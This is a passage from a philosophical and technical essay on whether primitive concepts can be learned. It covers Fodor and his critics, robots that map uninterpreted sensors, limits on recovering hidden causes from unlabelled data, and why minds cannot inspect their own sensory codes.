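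If seeing a doorknob triggers a concept without providing evidence for it, it is puzzling that people get the concept of a doorknob rather than that of a giraffe. Fodor answered that part of what makes something a doorknob is that it has this effect on minds like ours. In 2008 he added an intermediate stage, in which people learn a stereotype, a summary of what doorknobs are usually like. He proposed that a brain process with no psychological explanation then turns the stereotype into a concept.

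In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) object that this account conflicts with Fodor's own argument. If all learning is hypothesis testing, a learner would need the stereotype before she could learn it. If she can learn a stereotype some other way, she might learn a concept that way too. They also point out that people watched rocks fall for thousands of years without acquiring Newton's concept of gravity. A purely biological process would not depend so heavily on which books people had read.

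The example of gravity is a much weaker objection to triggering as an account of how people get the concept of red, which nobody gets from a physics course. Sundström observes that many of Fodor's critics think people can learn the concept of a carburettor but agree with him about primitive sensory concepts, which are the ones closest to a learner's raw signals.

### Whether learning has to test hypotheses

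The psychologist Jean Mandler told the symposium that newborns could hardly begin by testing hypotheses, since they have no concepts in which to state any. In her view, infants pick out patterns in what they see and redescribe them using about sixteen inborn notions, mostly spatial, such as containment, contact and the start of a path. They first understand an animal as something that starts moving by itself and responds to other things at a distance. Mandler therefore rejects Fodor's first premise, but in her account infants still build new concepts from an inborn stock. She also says that children may be three years old before they make progress with colour, so a concept without parts need not be among the first a child acquires.

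Sundström asks instead what Fodor means by "learning". He takes having a concept to mean being able to think about something without first doing or undergoing anything else. Suppose a man has never seen a certain shade of blue and does not know its name, its physical basis, or whether anything has that colour. Unlike the man in Hume's example, he has not seen the shades on either side. Sundström thinks this man cannot yet think about that exact shade, even if he understands how colours vary in general. After seeing it once, he can think that ripe tomatoes are not that colour.

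Fodor accepts that people acquire concepts in this way. Sundström finds that the process has only some of the features Fodor uses to distinguish learning. The man does not reason his way to the concept; he simply gains it once he has seen the shade, which counts against learning. But the process follows a general psychological rule, under which experiencing a quality tends to enable people to think about it. Fodor believed that processes governed by such rules are computational, and he treated being computational as a mark of learning.

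Sundström's other test is whether psychology can explain the change. He imagines a creature that acquires the concept of blue by seeing a white triangle. To understand why, we would probably have to look for some odd connection in its nervous system. We don't seem to need to do that when someone acquires the concept by seeing blue. So people learn the concept in one sense but not in another, and Sundström leaves open which sense should prevail.

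Fodor could keep his narrower definition of learning, but he would then have to group seeing blue with a lucky blow to the head, even though only seeing blue has a regular connection with the color. Sundström's case also starts with a visual system that can already respond to the shade. It explains how an experience becomes available for thought, which happens after a learner first sorts its raw signals.

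Margolis and Laurence describe another kind of learning without hypotheses, using a model that Margolis (1998) first set out in *How to Acquire a Concept*. They borrow Fodor's own theory of content, on which a concept is about zebras because zebras reliably activate it. To acquire the concept, a person needs an internal mechanism that maintains this connection. They call it a *sustaining mechanism*.

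When a child first sees zebras, she records their shape, stripes and way of moving, and links these to a new mental symbol. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature. A painted horse may activate the symbol, but she will stop judging it to be a zebra when she learns it is a painted horse. The symbol therefore depends on zebras in a way that it does not depend on painted horses. She never has to state what makes something a zebra or test a hypothesis about it.

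Fodor replied that someone might acquire such a mechanism by being dropped on his head. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few freak cases cannot show that the normal process isn't a form of learning. Normally, the mind changes in response to its surroundings, through systems whose function is to make such changes, and what it gains is related in content to what it experienced. I find no reason in Fodor's reply to deny any of this.

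However, Sundström reads Margolis and Laurence as requiring the child to already have concepts of the stripes, shapes and movements she uses to fix the new symbol. On this reading, the model would explain how she learns a primitive concept of zebras but not how she gets her concept of black, a limit that matters for learning from raw signals.

Margolis and Laurence also defend hypothesis testing itself, at least for complex concepts. They imagine a dancer who watches a Scottish country dance several times, correcting her idea of its eight moves as she goes, until she notices the one she has been leaving out. She is sure of the answer before she has put the complete sequence together in her mind, so she has the evidence before she has the concept. This is a good reply to Fodor's claim that even complex concepts are unlearnable, but it does not show that primitive ones can be learned, because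 the dancer could already think about each move.

### Symbols that come before their meaning

The psychologist Susan Carey suggests that a learner can start with a symbol that means almost nothing. In her main example, which Rule and Piantadosi summarise, children first learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as little more than a rhyme. They then match the first few words to their existing representations of small sets of objects, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey argues that the resulting number concepts go beyond anything the children could represent at the start.

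Rule and Piantadosi complain that she does not specify which analogies a child can consider. If the child's mind already contains a language for stating them, a follower of Fodor will say that this language could always express the number concepts.

Relations alone probably cannot give a symbol its meaning either. At the symposium, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that children build causal diagrams and add new variables when the existing ones cannot account for what they observe. Fodor objected that one diagram can fit very different subjects. A diagram of rhinoceroses being afraid of mice may have the same shape as one of trains running over people, and nobody could tell from the shape which is about trains. Gopnik had already said that some of the variables start out with other links to the world, such as spatial information. The children Carey describes also have such links, since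 they can see one, two or three objects. Placeholders therefore work best where part of the structure already has a meaning.

Weiskopf (2008), in *The Origins of Concepts*, treats learning a concept as gaining the ability to use a new representation of a property. In Rule and Piantadosi's illustration of his view, someone who has no concept of a sandwich might think of one as "the kind of thing I had for lunch", and then give that kind its own mental symbol. If she has pizza for lunch the next day, the description will refer to pizza, but the symbol will still refer to sandwiches. Her old concepts helped her find the property, even though they aren't equivalent to the new concept. This leaves a gap in Fodor's argument, because he assumed that a learner's hypothesis must have the same content as the concept she ends up with.

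### Parts that are not concepts

Rule and Piantadosi think much of the debate depends on the word "primitive", which they find used in three senses. In the first, which they adopt, a primitive concept has no other concepts as parts. In the second, it is a concept that psychology has to take as basic, leaving any further analysis to a science such as neuroscience. In the third, it is any item with its own name, as in programs that build libraries of reusable code, where a primitive can stand for a long and complicated procedure.

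A concept that is primitive in the first sense can still, like unit 4, have parts of another kind, as a letter in a computer file has bits. If the mind is a computation, as Fodor himself believed, then concepts are computations too and can be built from simpler ones. A learner could then test combinations of these simpler computations and keep a useful one as a new concept. This would also explain why people struggle to define the verb "paint", since its definition may consist of computations that nobody has named and that have no exact equivalent in English.

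Their computational examples show how little a system needs to begin with. Rule 110 works on a row of black and white squares. Eight rules fix the next colour of each square from its present colour and those of its two neighbours, and a suitable starting row can carry out any computation at all. Combinatory logic manages the same with two operations, S and K:

$$K\,x\,y = x \qquad\qquad S\,x\,y\,z = x\,z\,(y\,z)$$

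Neither $S$ nor $K$ alone returns its input unchanged, but the combination $S\,K\,K$ does, since $S\,K\,K\,x = K\,x\,(K\,x) = x$. Systems that can express every computation are called *Turing-universal*. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are among them, partly because people can learn to use and reason about such systems. If so, learning cannot add to what a mind could express with unlimited time and memory, because that already includes every computation.

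Because real minds have limited capacity, learning can expand the range of thoughts they can express. Suppose a mind can combine no more than five symbols at once, so it cannot express a thought that needs six. If it divides the six into two groups of three and names each group, it can express the same thought with two symbols. Fodor knew that such limits existed but considered them theoretically uninteresting.

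Rule and Piantadosi also reject the assumption that a learner either has a concept or lacks it. They measure possession by the information that the learner itself contributes:

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

Here $T(c)$ is the total number of bits needed to specify the concept $c$, and $R(c)$ is the number the learner must still extract from its environment to represent it. They illustrate the measure with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits.

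| What the program offers | Bits the user must supply | Share already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| A keyboard only | 587,000 | about 0% |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences, unlabelled | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters, unlabelled | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94 per cent for the sentence buttons. That figure is a natural logarithm. The table uses base 2, which gives bits and which they use for the chapters.)

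All four programs can produce the same texts, but some already contain far more of this one than others. Similarly, a mind that starts with only a few universal operations has almost none of the concept of a carburettor, and needs something like a class on car repair to supply the rest. The amount a learner already has can even be negative, since someone with firm Newtonian habits of thought may need more information to grasp relativity than the theory itself contains.

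On this account, someone fully possesses a concept while using it, and usually possesses it slightly less afterwards, because she needs some information to select it again. That sounds more like ease of recall than possession. Sundström's definition, on which a person has a concept if she can think about the thing straight away, avoids this problem. Rule and Piantadosi concede that finding parts below the level of concepts does not by itself defeat Fodor's 2008 argument, which also applies to concepts with parts. To defeat it, they rely on their graded view of possession.

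### A seventh unit

To see what a new primitive would involve, suppose that unit 4 of the six-unit machine has settled at the weights (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). A red lamp shines on the sensor and gives readings near (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), then an orange-red lamp gives readings near (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). Unit 4 is the nearest unit to both, so the controller receives "unit 4" each time.

The controller can combine its labels in any way using "and", "or", "not" and "straight after". None of the resulting sentences will distinguish the lamps, because the truth of each sentence depends only on the labels, and the labels are identical.

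Now suppose the classifier can also add units. When the readings assigned to a unit form two clumps, the classifier adds a new unit at the centre of the clump further from the existing one. After enough readings from both lamps, it adds unit 7 at (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). A reading of (0.9, 0.38, 0.1) is at a squared distance of 0.0324 from unit 4 but only 0.0004 from unit 7, so it is assigned to unit 7 and the controller receives a new label. The controller can now stop for the red lamp and keep going for the orange-red one.

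"Unit 7" is primitive for the controller, and no sentence in its old labels was equivalent to it. The controller did not test a hypothesis, but the change was also unlike the effect of a blow to the head, because the new unit's position depended on the light. A purple lamp would have put it somewhere else. The engineer can define unit 7 as she defined unit 4, in terms that the controller lacks. The hardware can therefore build units that the controller cannot express with the labels it has at any given time.

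### Whether the concept was there all along

Fodor's best rejoinder is that nothing really new has appeared. If the classifier stores each weight in 8 bits, a unit's three weights take 24 bits and have 16,777,216 possible settings. The engineer could have printed them all before switching the machine on, and the list would have included unit 7's setting, so training only selected it. According to Rule and Piantadosi, the philosopher Georges Rey makes a similar reply to Carey. He grants that children increase the expressive power they can actually use, but denies that they increase what their minds could in principle express.

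Rey's distinction is sound, and it explains why Fodor's critics seem to disagree. Margolis and Laurence say that learning can increase the expressive power of the conceptual system, which is true of the controller, since it gained a distinction it could not draw before. Rule and Piantadosi say that a mind's theoretical power cannot grow, and this is true of the hardware, which could always have built unit 7.

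But the rejoinder does not show that the machine already *had* the concept. Before the orange-red lamp came on, no state of the machine stood for that kind of light, and the controller could not have acted on it. Carey objects that if people have a concept whenever some process of development could produce it, then everyone already has every concept they will ever have, which even a fierce opponent of innate ideas could accept. Rule and Piantadosi make the point with the example of someone who picks four avocados and ends up with ten. She must have started with six, and it would be strange to say that she had ten all along because she could have picked more.

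Counting bits also distinguishes this kind of learning from triggering. If all 16,777,216 settings were equally likely at the start, the light had to supply all 24 bits. Suppose instead that the engineer had stored the weights of unit 7 in advance and any bright flash would switch the unit on. The flash would supply about one bit, for whether it had happened, and the weights would come from the engineer. Both machines would end up with the same unit, but only the second would have had the concept stored before the flash. A design that allowed just 16 settings would fall in between, with 4 bits from the light and 20 from the engineer.

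Fodor could still say that the classifier was testing hypotheses in a code of its own, and that this code was innate. If the weights count as concepts, his second premise still holds, because the classifier only ever used settings that its code allows. But he would then have to accept concepts that the controller cannot use. In 1981 he himself suggested that a complex concept might at first be available only for forming hypotheses, and become available for reasoning and memory once the evidence had confirmed it, and he was willing to call that learning, in a sense. Unit 7 fits this description well if we treat the classifier's numbers as the parts of the complex concept.

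The rejoinder is right that every design has limits. The classifier can place a new unit anywhere among its three channels, but none of those channels responds to infrared light. Two lamps that differ only in infrared would give it identical readings, so no added unit could tell them apart. Making the classifier Turing-universal would not help, because it could still compute only from those readings.

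## What a learner can recover from signals nobody has labelled

The six-unit machine's engineer chose its three channels and set up the classifier to treat them as coordinates of a single point. A learner might start with less help. Suppose an engineer connects a program to a robot through wires. Some carry numbers into the program and others carry numbers out, but the program has no information about what any of them does.

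Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, wrote a program for this situation and tested it on simulated robots. Their main robot moved around a 6 by 4 metre room with some obstacles. It had 29 sensor wires. The first 24 came from a ring of distance sensors, one of which was broken and always gave 0.2. Another wire carried the battery voltage, and the last four came from a compass. Two outgoing wires set the speeds of the right and left treads. The program started with general mathematical methods and one fact about the robot, that nothing changes when both outgoing signals are zero.

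### Grouping the sensors and finding their layout

The program first wandered for five minutes, choosing a random pair of motor signals every second, and collected 3,000 sets of readings. It then compared every pair of sensors in two ways. One measure was the average gap between their readings at the same moment:

$$d_1(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_i(t) - x_j(t)|$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the number of readings. For example, if one sensor reads 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and a second reads 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, the average gap between their readings is about 0.07. If a third sensor reads 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, its average gap from the first is about 0.57. Neighbouring distance sensors tend to face the same wall, so the gap between their readings is usually small.

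The other measure compared how often each sensor gave low, medium or high readings, regardless of when it gave them. It could distinguish a touch sensor, which reads only 0 or 1, from a light sensor, which also gives values in between.

The program counted two sensors as similar if, on both measures, the difference between them was less than twice the difference between each sensor and its closest match. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring failed this test because they faced different walls, so the program also grouped sensors connected by a chain of similar neighbours. All 23 working distance sensors ended up in one group. The broken sensor, the battery wire and the four compass wires each stayed alone.

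To find the layout of the group, the program looked for 23 points whose distances from one another matched the 253 average gaps. An exact fit can require up to 22 dimensions, but most of them add very little. A standard technique called metric scaling ranks the dimensions by how much they contribute, and the program kept those before the sharpest drop, which left two. It then adjusted the points to improve the fit. The points formed a ring with the sensors in the right order and a gap where the broken one belonged. When Pierce and Kuipers replaced the ring with a small camera with a 5-by-5 array of light sensors, the same steps produced a two-dimensional grid.

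The program could not determine which way round the ring went or how it was rotated, because mirror images and rotated copies have the same distances between their points. It had to pick one arbitrarily.

The layout also depends on where the robot has been. In a narrow room, the best fit for the same ring had four dimensions, probably because sensors that pointed in opposite directions along the room often gave similar readings. The method needs the sensors to share a scale, too. If every second sensor reported 1 minus its usual reading, the ring would carry the same information, but neighbouring sensors would no longer have similar readings.

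### Learning what the motors do

Once the program has a layout, it can detect movement across it. If a low reading passes from one sensor to the next, something has shifted relative to the robot. Over 20 minutes, the program tried each of 32 pairs of motor signals many times and averaged the movement patterns that each pair produced. It then used principal component analysis, which finds a few basic patterns that can be added together to approximate the rest.

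The strongest pattern was a pure rotation, and the next was forward movement. The program matched the first to the motor signals (−0.66, 0.74), which drive the treads in opposite directions, and the second to (0.74, 0.68), which drive both forwards. It could then command the robot to turn or advance. Pierce and Kuipers also tried a robot whose two wires controlled turning and advancing directly, instead of each controlling a tread, and the program arrived at the same pair of commands.

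Next the program looked for quantities it could control, and found the distance to a nearby wall. This allowed it to follow walls and reduce the room to a set of recognisable places joined by paths. In a circular room three metres across, it found no quantity it could control, because its tests were designed for a steady distance and a robot driving alongside a curved wall soon gets closer to it or further away.

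Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later wrote in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* that the 1997 work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem. The simulated sensors had no noise, and nothing moved except the robot. Even so, a program given no labels found out which of its inputs belonged together and what its outputs did.

### Counting the dimensions of space

Pierce and Kuipers found structure in the robot's body, while the mathematician Henri Poincaré had suggested in 1895 how a mind might discover the structure of the space around it. If a lamp slides to the left, the image on your retina changes, but you can get the earlier image back by turning your eyes. If the lamp changes colour, no eye movement will bring the earlier image back. Poincaré thought that the idea of space comes from the changes a creature can cancel by moving.

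Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this idea into a procedure by which a simulated organism can work out how many dimensions its space has, whatever the wiring of its inputs and outputs. It depends on a simple count. Let $m$ be the number of independent ways the input can vary when only the organism moves, $e$ the number when only its surroundings move, and $b$ the number when both do. Any variation that either side could produce appears in both $m$ and $e$ but only once in $b$. The number of these shared variations is therefore

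$$d = m + e - b$$

Suppose an eye slides along a rail and a lamp slides along a parallel rail. Only the lamp's position relative to the eye affects the input, so $m$, $e$ and $b$ are all 1, and $d = 1$, which is the correct dimension for this space. Adding an eyelid that can let in more or less light raises $m$ and $b$ to 2 but leaves $d$ at 1, because nothing outside the eye can have the same effect as the eyelid.

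But if the lamp also has a dimmer, the eye can cancel a change in brightness by opening its eyelid. Then $m$, $e$ and $b$ are all 2, so $d$ is 2, although the lamp still moves along a single line. The procedure counts every kind of change the organism can cancel, so $d$ equals the dimension of its movements in space only if it can't cancel any other kind of change.

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied a later version of the algorithm to a virtual rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. Its environment consisted of nine light sources moving in three dimensions. A random mixing step turned the rat's 90 sensor signals into 300 numbers, and another random step turned 300 motor outputs into 16 controls for the head and eyes. The algorithm had access only to the two sets of 300 numbers.

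Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, used a simpler head that could rotate but not travel, with three lights that moved on a sphere around it. The counts were as follows. (Those for the simpler head are the correct values, against which Laflaquière and colleagues tested their methods.)

| Independent ways the input can vary | Rotating head | Virtual rat |
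|---|---|---|
| Only the surroundings move ($e$) | 6 | 27 |
| Only the body moves ($m$) | 9 | 14 |
| Both move ($b$) | 12 | 35 |
| Either could produce ($d$) | 3 | 6 |

Six is correct for the rat, because a rigid object in ordinary space can travel in three independent directions and rotate in three independent ways. The algorithm also found motor commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids in an uncoordinated way. It had not yet separated travel from rotation.

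Unlike the average gaps in the ring of sensors, these results do not depend on how the sensors encode their input. Philipona and colleagues prove that if one sensory code is an invertible recoding of another, exactly the same changes to the body and its surroundings leave the input unchanged under both. Their example is a light sensor near a single small lamp. The sensor's readings depend on how it is built, but they are equal at all points the same distance from the lamp, and would still be equal if every reading were cubed.

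The rat's body had 16 controls, but the algorithm counted only 14 because its data could not distinguish the pupil from the eyelids in either eye. Both affected the input only through the total amount of light that entered the eye.

Measuring the dimensions is difficult in practice. Laflaquière and colleagues found that a standard method worked well for movements within a millionth of a degree but got worse as movements became larger. Their first attempt at a method for larger movements never gave the right value of $m$ or $b$. In the simulations, the experimenters could also hold the surroundings still while the body moved, which a real creature cannot do.

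The method requires movement, because a creature that only watched could not discover which changes it could cancel. Achille and Soatto also argue that a learner needs some control over its observations to understand physical objects, and that such control helps vision more than hearing.

### From a stream of numbers to things

A learner that has discovered space may still not have discovered that the space contains objects. Philipona and colleagues described extracting objects as their ultimate goal. Kuipers (2005), in *Consciousness*, proposed a way for a robot to connect symbols for objects to its sensor stream, but reported no experiment.

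He points out that a pair of colour cameras produces more than 440 megabits per second, far too much for a robot to store or reason about. He suggests the robot use *trackers*, which are pointers to parts of the stream. A tracker for a person follows the person's image across the scene and predicts where it will be next, so that it can cope with a brief interruption. It may have further trackers under it for the head, arms and legs. The rest of the program receives a symbol that stays the same while the image changes. To find out the colour of the person's coat, the program follows the pointer and reads the current data.

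"Unit 4" is a poorer symbol than this, because the controller can't trace it back to the readings. But a tracker needs some criterion for what counts as its object. Kuipers says that a new tracker can be started either by reasoning or by a feature that stands out in the stream, such as a patch of unusual colour. This may be enough to find a red ball on grass. It doesn't show how a robot first gets the idea of a person, so trackers better explain how a concept stays attached to the world than where it comes from.

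A concept can also describe something inside the learner. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a brain in two parts: an A-brain connected to the outside world, and a B-brain connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain could form concepts such as "going round in circles", which describe what the A-brain is doing whether it is solving a puzzle or looking for food. If Minsky is right, such concepts have as real a basis as the concept of a wall. Like Pierce and Kuipers's program, the B-brain would have to learn from inputs that nobody has labelled.

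### Two sets of causes behind the same data

The learners described so far have recovered how their inputs relate to one another. A more ambitious goal is to recover the separate hidden causes of those inputs, but mathematicians can show that the data often fit many different sets of causes equally well.

Suppose a lamp varies in warmth of colour, $z_1$, and in brightness, $z_2$. The two vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner observes only the sensor readings $x = g(z)$, where $g$ is the fixed process that turns the lamp's state, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, into those readings.

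With $n$ causes of this kind, the probability density of a state $z$ is

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-n/2}\, e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$$

The formula depends only on $\lVert z\rVert$, the distance of $z$ from the origin. For the lamp, states on the same circle around the origin therefore have the same density. A rotation $R$ moves points around these circles without stretching anything, so the rotated variables $y = Rz$ have the same density as $z$. They are also independent, and each follows the bell curve.

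A second learner can now treat $y$ as the true causes. Since $z = R^{-1}y$, it only has to undo the rotation before applying $g$:

$$x = g(z) = g(R^{-1}y) = (g \circ R^{-1})(y)$$

The small circle means that $R^{-1}$ is applied first and $g$ second. Both accounts give the same reading for any given state of the lamp and the same predicted frequency for each reading.

To put numbers on this, let the lamp produce the readings $x = (z_1 + z_2,\; z_2)$, and let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees, which gives

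$$y_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \qquad\qquad y_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

| State of the lamp | First account: warmth, brightness | Second account: $y_1$, $y_2$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, average brightness | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Average warmth, bright | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |
| Warm and bright | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (2, 1) |

The second account has one cause that makes the lamp warmer and brighter together, and another that makes it brighter but cooler. The readings are consistent with this account, odd as it may seem. Achille and Soatto call two concepts *indistinguishable* if the complete sets of data they could produce are the same. The two accounts of the lamp are indistinguishable in this sense, so more readings of the same kind would not help a learner choose between them.

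### Why independence does not settle the matter

The rotation argument relies on a special property of the bell curve. Suppose instead that warmth and brightness are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the possible states fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At the corner where $y_1$ is largest, $y_2$ has to be 0, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. A learner that knew the causes were independent, and that $g$ only added them in fixed proportions, could reject the rotated account.

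It loses this advantage if $g$ can be any process. In *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999), Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that without limits on $g$, there are always infinitely many sets of independent causes that fit the data. One way to construct such a set is to replace the first reading with its percentile among all first readings, then the second reading with its percentile among cases with the same first reading, and so on. The second percentile is evenly spread whatever the first one was, so the two are independent.

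For the lamp with bell-curve causes, we can follow the same steps using positions on a bell curve instead of percentiles. If we start with the first reading, $z_1 + z_2$, we get exactly the rotated causes $y_1$ and $y_2$, while starting with the second reading, $z_2$, gives brightness and then warmth. The learner has no basis for choosing between these orders, because the order of the wires is arbitrary.

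Hyvärinen and Pajunen also found a case in which stricter limits help. If there are two causes and $g$ preserves angles on a small scale, the solution is unique up to a rotation, given some further assumptions.

Francesco Locatello, Stefan Bauer and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). For two or more independent causes with any probability density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to transform them into new causes that have exactly the same distribution, such that almost everywhere each new cause depends on every old one. In the example of the evenly spread lamp, we can stretch each cause until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and then reverse the stretching. The new causes are again independent and evenly spread over a square, but each of them mixes warmth with brightness.

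These theorems imply that a learner can recover warmth and brightness from unlabelled data only by relying on something besides the distribution of its readings, such as a preference for simple mappings, which may or may not suit the world it is in.

### What can break the tie

Real signals arrive in order, and the lamp example has ignored this so far. Suppose that warmth changes slowly, so that its correlation from one second to the next is $\rho_1 = 0.9$. Brightness flickers, with $\rho_2 = 0.1$. Each still varies independently of the other. For causes rotated by an angle $\theta$, the correlation between $y_1$ now and $y_2$ a second later is

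$$(\rho_2 - \rho_1)\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

At 45 degrees this is −0.4. In the second account, one cause therefore helps to predict the other's future, which contradicts the claim that the two are independent. The expression is zero only when $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and those rotations only swap the causes or reverse their signs. But if warmth and brightness changed at the same speed, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ would be equal and this test could not distinguish the two accounts.

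An intervention can also distinguish the two accounts. Suppose someone turns a dial that doubles the standard deviation of brightness and leaves warmth alone. In the first account, one cause has become more variable. In the second, both have, and they now have a correlation of 0.6. A learner can reject the second account if it assumes that each intervention affects only one cause. It needs this assumption because the readings alone are also consistent with the dial having affected both causes in the second account.

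Extra labels help in a similar way, even if they identify neither cause. If each reading is labelled day or night, and brightness varies more during the day, the learner can compare the two groups of readings as it compared readings from before and after someone turned the dial. A robot could get such labels from a clock or another sensor.

All three calculations assume that $g$ is a weighted sum, and curved mappings require further conditions. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved in 2017 that a learner can recover independent signals from any smooth, invertible mixture if each signal depends strongly enough on its own past. This dependence must also differ in a certain way from the kind found in bell-curve processes, so the theorem would not cover the lamp as described here.

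### The choice of units

Even a successful learner does not recover everything an engineer could write down. It may list brightness as the first cause or the second, and it may measure either cause upwards or downwards, so two causes have eight equally good descriptions. Its units are also arbitrary, since it could double all its values for brightness and halve the weight it gives them. If $g$ can be curved, the learner could also replace the values with their cubes. Pierce and Kuipers's program had to make a smaller arbitrary choice, which was whether to draw the ring of sensors one way round or the other.

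What the data can fix, given enough variety and the right assumptions, is how many independent ways there are for things to vary, which changes cancel each other, and sometimes which variations belong to separate causes. (Whether any rearrangement of human colour experiences would also leave everything else unchanged is a further question.)

When the data do not determine a single set of causes, they also do not determine which representations are primitive. The first learner might have primitive representations of warmth and brightness, and the second of $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each can define the other's primitives exactly if it can do arithmetic with its own. The first can define $y_1$ as the sum of warmth and brightness, divided by $\sqrt2$, and the second can define warmth as $y_1 - y_2$, divided by $\sqrt2$. But their representations cannot be paired one for one, because neither $y_1$ nor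 $y_2$ alone matches warmth.

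## Learners that cannot inspect how their own sensory codes are made

The controller of the six-unit machine receives the label "unit 4" but no information about the weights that produce it. If the controller could answer questions and the engineer asked why it had stopped the wheels, it could say that it had received "unit 4". If she asked how it knew that this was unit 4 and not unit 3, it could not explain, although she could do so in a sentence. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that people are in much the same position with colours, tastes and pains, and that this is why such things seem impossible to explain.

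### A system that can report a colour but not how it knew

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers describes such a system by following colour information through human vision. Light reaches the eye as a mixture of many wavelengths. Three kinds of cone cell each respond to the amount of light in a broad band of wavelengths. Because the bands are broad and overlap, many distinctions in the original light are lost at this first stage. Later stages convert the three responses into a position on three axes, perhaps red to green, yellow to blue, and dark to light. The processes that produce speech have access only to that position.

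According to Chalmers, such a system could not report that a surface reflects light of 500 to 600 nanometres, because that information has been lost. It also could not report that some of its neurons are firing 50 times a second, because that information, though still in the brain, doesn't reach the reporting process. The system can tell red from green immediately and reliably, but in Chalmers's words it "has no idea how it does it". If someone asks what the difference is, it can only answer that this one is red and that one is green, or that they just look different.

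Chalmers says it would be odd to design a machine that explained its knowledge of a red tricycle by listing its active sensors. Following the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he says a system doesn't need such detailed access to its own low-level parts. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1972) could perceive a virtual world, draw conclusions about it and give limited justifications for them, but it had no knowledge of the code it was written in.

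The amount of data is another reason to leave the details out. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, imagines an eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light. A single glance would produce a million-digit number. A reporting process that received all of it would have to repeat the visual processing before it could find the tricycle.

A system could lack access to its workings and still describe its situation differently. It might report that the word "red" had simply popped into its head, much as people with blindsight, a result of brain damage, can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. Chalmers replies that a system that had to wait for hunches would be inefficient, because a tennis player has to react to the ball before she forms any judgement about it. His reply concerns which design is more natural, and he accepts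 that the other may be coherent. Hidden workings therefore explain why a system cannot answer "How do you know?", but they don't guarantee that it will go on to talk about the indescribable quality of red. Chalmers calls his own account a "plausible-sounding just-so story" that still needs empirical research. (He also denies that explaining such reports would explain consciousness itself.)

### Symbols whose parts are out of reach

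The artificial intelligence researcher Gary Drescher finds a model for these reports in the programming language Lisp. A Lisp program can create a symbol called a gensym, store it, pass it around and compare it with other symbols, but the comparison shows only whether two symbols are the same. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher* (2016), a set of interview notes, quotes his explanation that a gensym "has no parts or properties, as far as the Lisp program can discern", except its identity. The computer still stores the gensym as a pattern of bits, which an engineer with the right tools can inspect.

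Drescher suggests that the brain may treat sensations in a similar way. When a light goes out, the part of the mind that reports on experience would register that one sensation has replaced another, but nothing about how the brain produced either. He calls this part the Cartesian Camcorder because he pictures it as an internal recorder. On his theory, a sensation is unconscious when it first occurs and becomes conscious when other parts of the mind replay the recording. The recording is a summary in the person's existing concepts rather than a copy of the raw data. If a sensation goes into the summary as a gensym, replaying it more often will not reveal any parts.

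In Drescher's view, nobody can describe the look of red because we lack access to the neural pattern that constitutes the sensation. A scientist with suitable instruments could in principle find that pattern, but the person having the sensation cannot. Many people instead attribute the difficulty to each person's private access to their own experience.

This is a good explanation of why she can't analyse red. It is less helpful with Locke's blind man, who lacks the sensation itself.

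A plain gensym also hides too much. People can tell that orange is more like red than like blue, which a program could not work out from three gensyms. The Open Philanthropy notes therefore describe a looser version, in which the symbols arrive with some comparisons attached, such as differences in brightness or the distances between colours in a space of red, green and blue values. Suppose that red is (1, 0, 0), orange is (1, 0.5, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). The reporting process would receive the three symbols and these distances:

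| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.50 |
| Red and blue | 1.41 |
| Orange and blue | 1.50 |

The learner could now report that orange is close to red and far from blue. It could not report that this orange consists of red light with half as much green, because many other sets of coordinates give the same three distances. Similarly, the program that found the ring of distance sensors could not distinguish the ring from its mirror image.

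The looser version fits Hume's remark that blue and green resemble each other without sharing any part, since a distance can relate two symbols even when the parts of both are hidden. Drescher presents all this as intuition rather than an established theory. He worries that neuroscience and artificial intelligence may not yet be advanced enough to support a convincing model of human consciousness.

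### McDermott's locked terms

In a draft paper, *The Logic of Qualia*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2014) tried to specify which comparisons are passed on. He represents the colour of a surface by three numbers, which give its lightness, the balance of green against red in the light it reflects, and the balance of yellow against blue. In his account, some parts of the mind use these numbers to find objects and guide movement. Another part records visual judgements, which allows a person to notice and correct mistakes.

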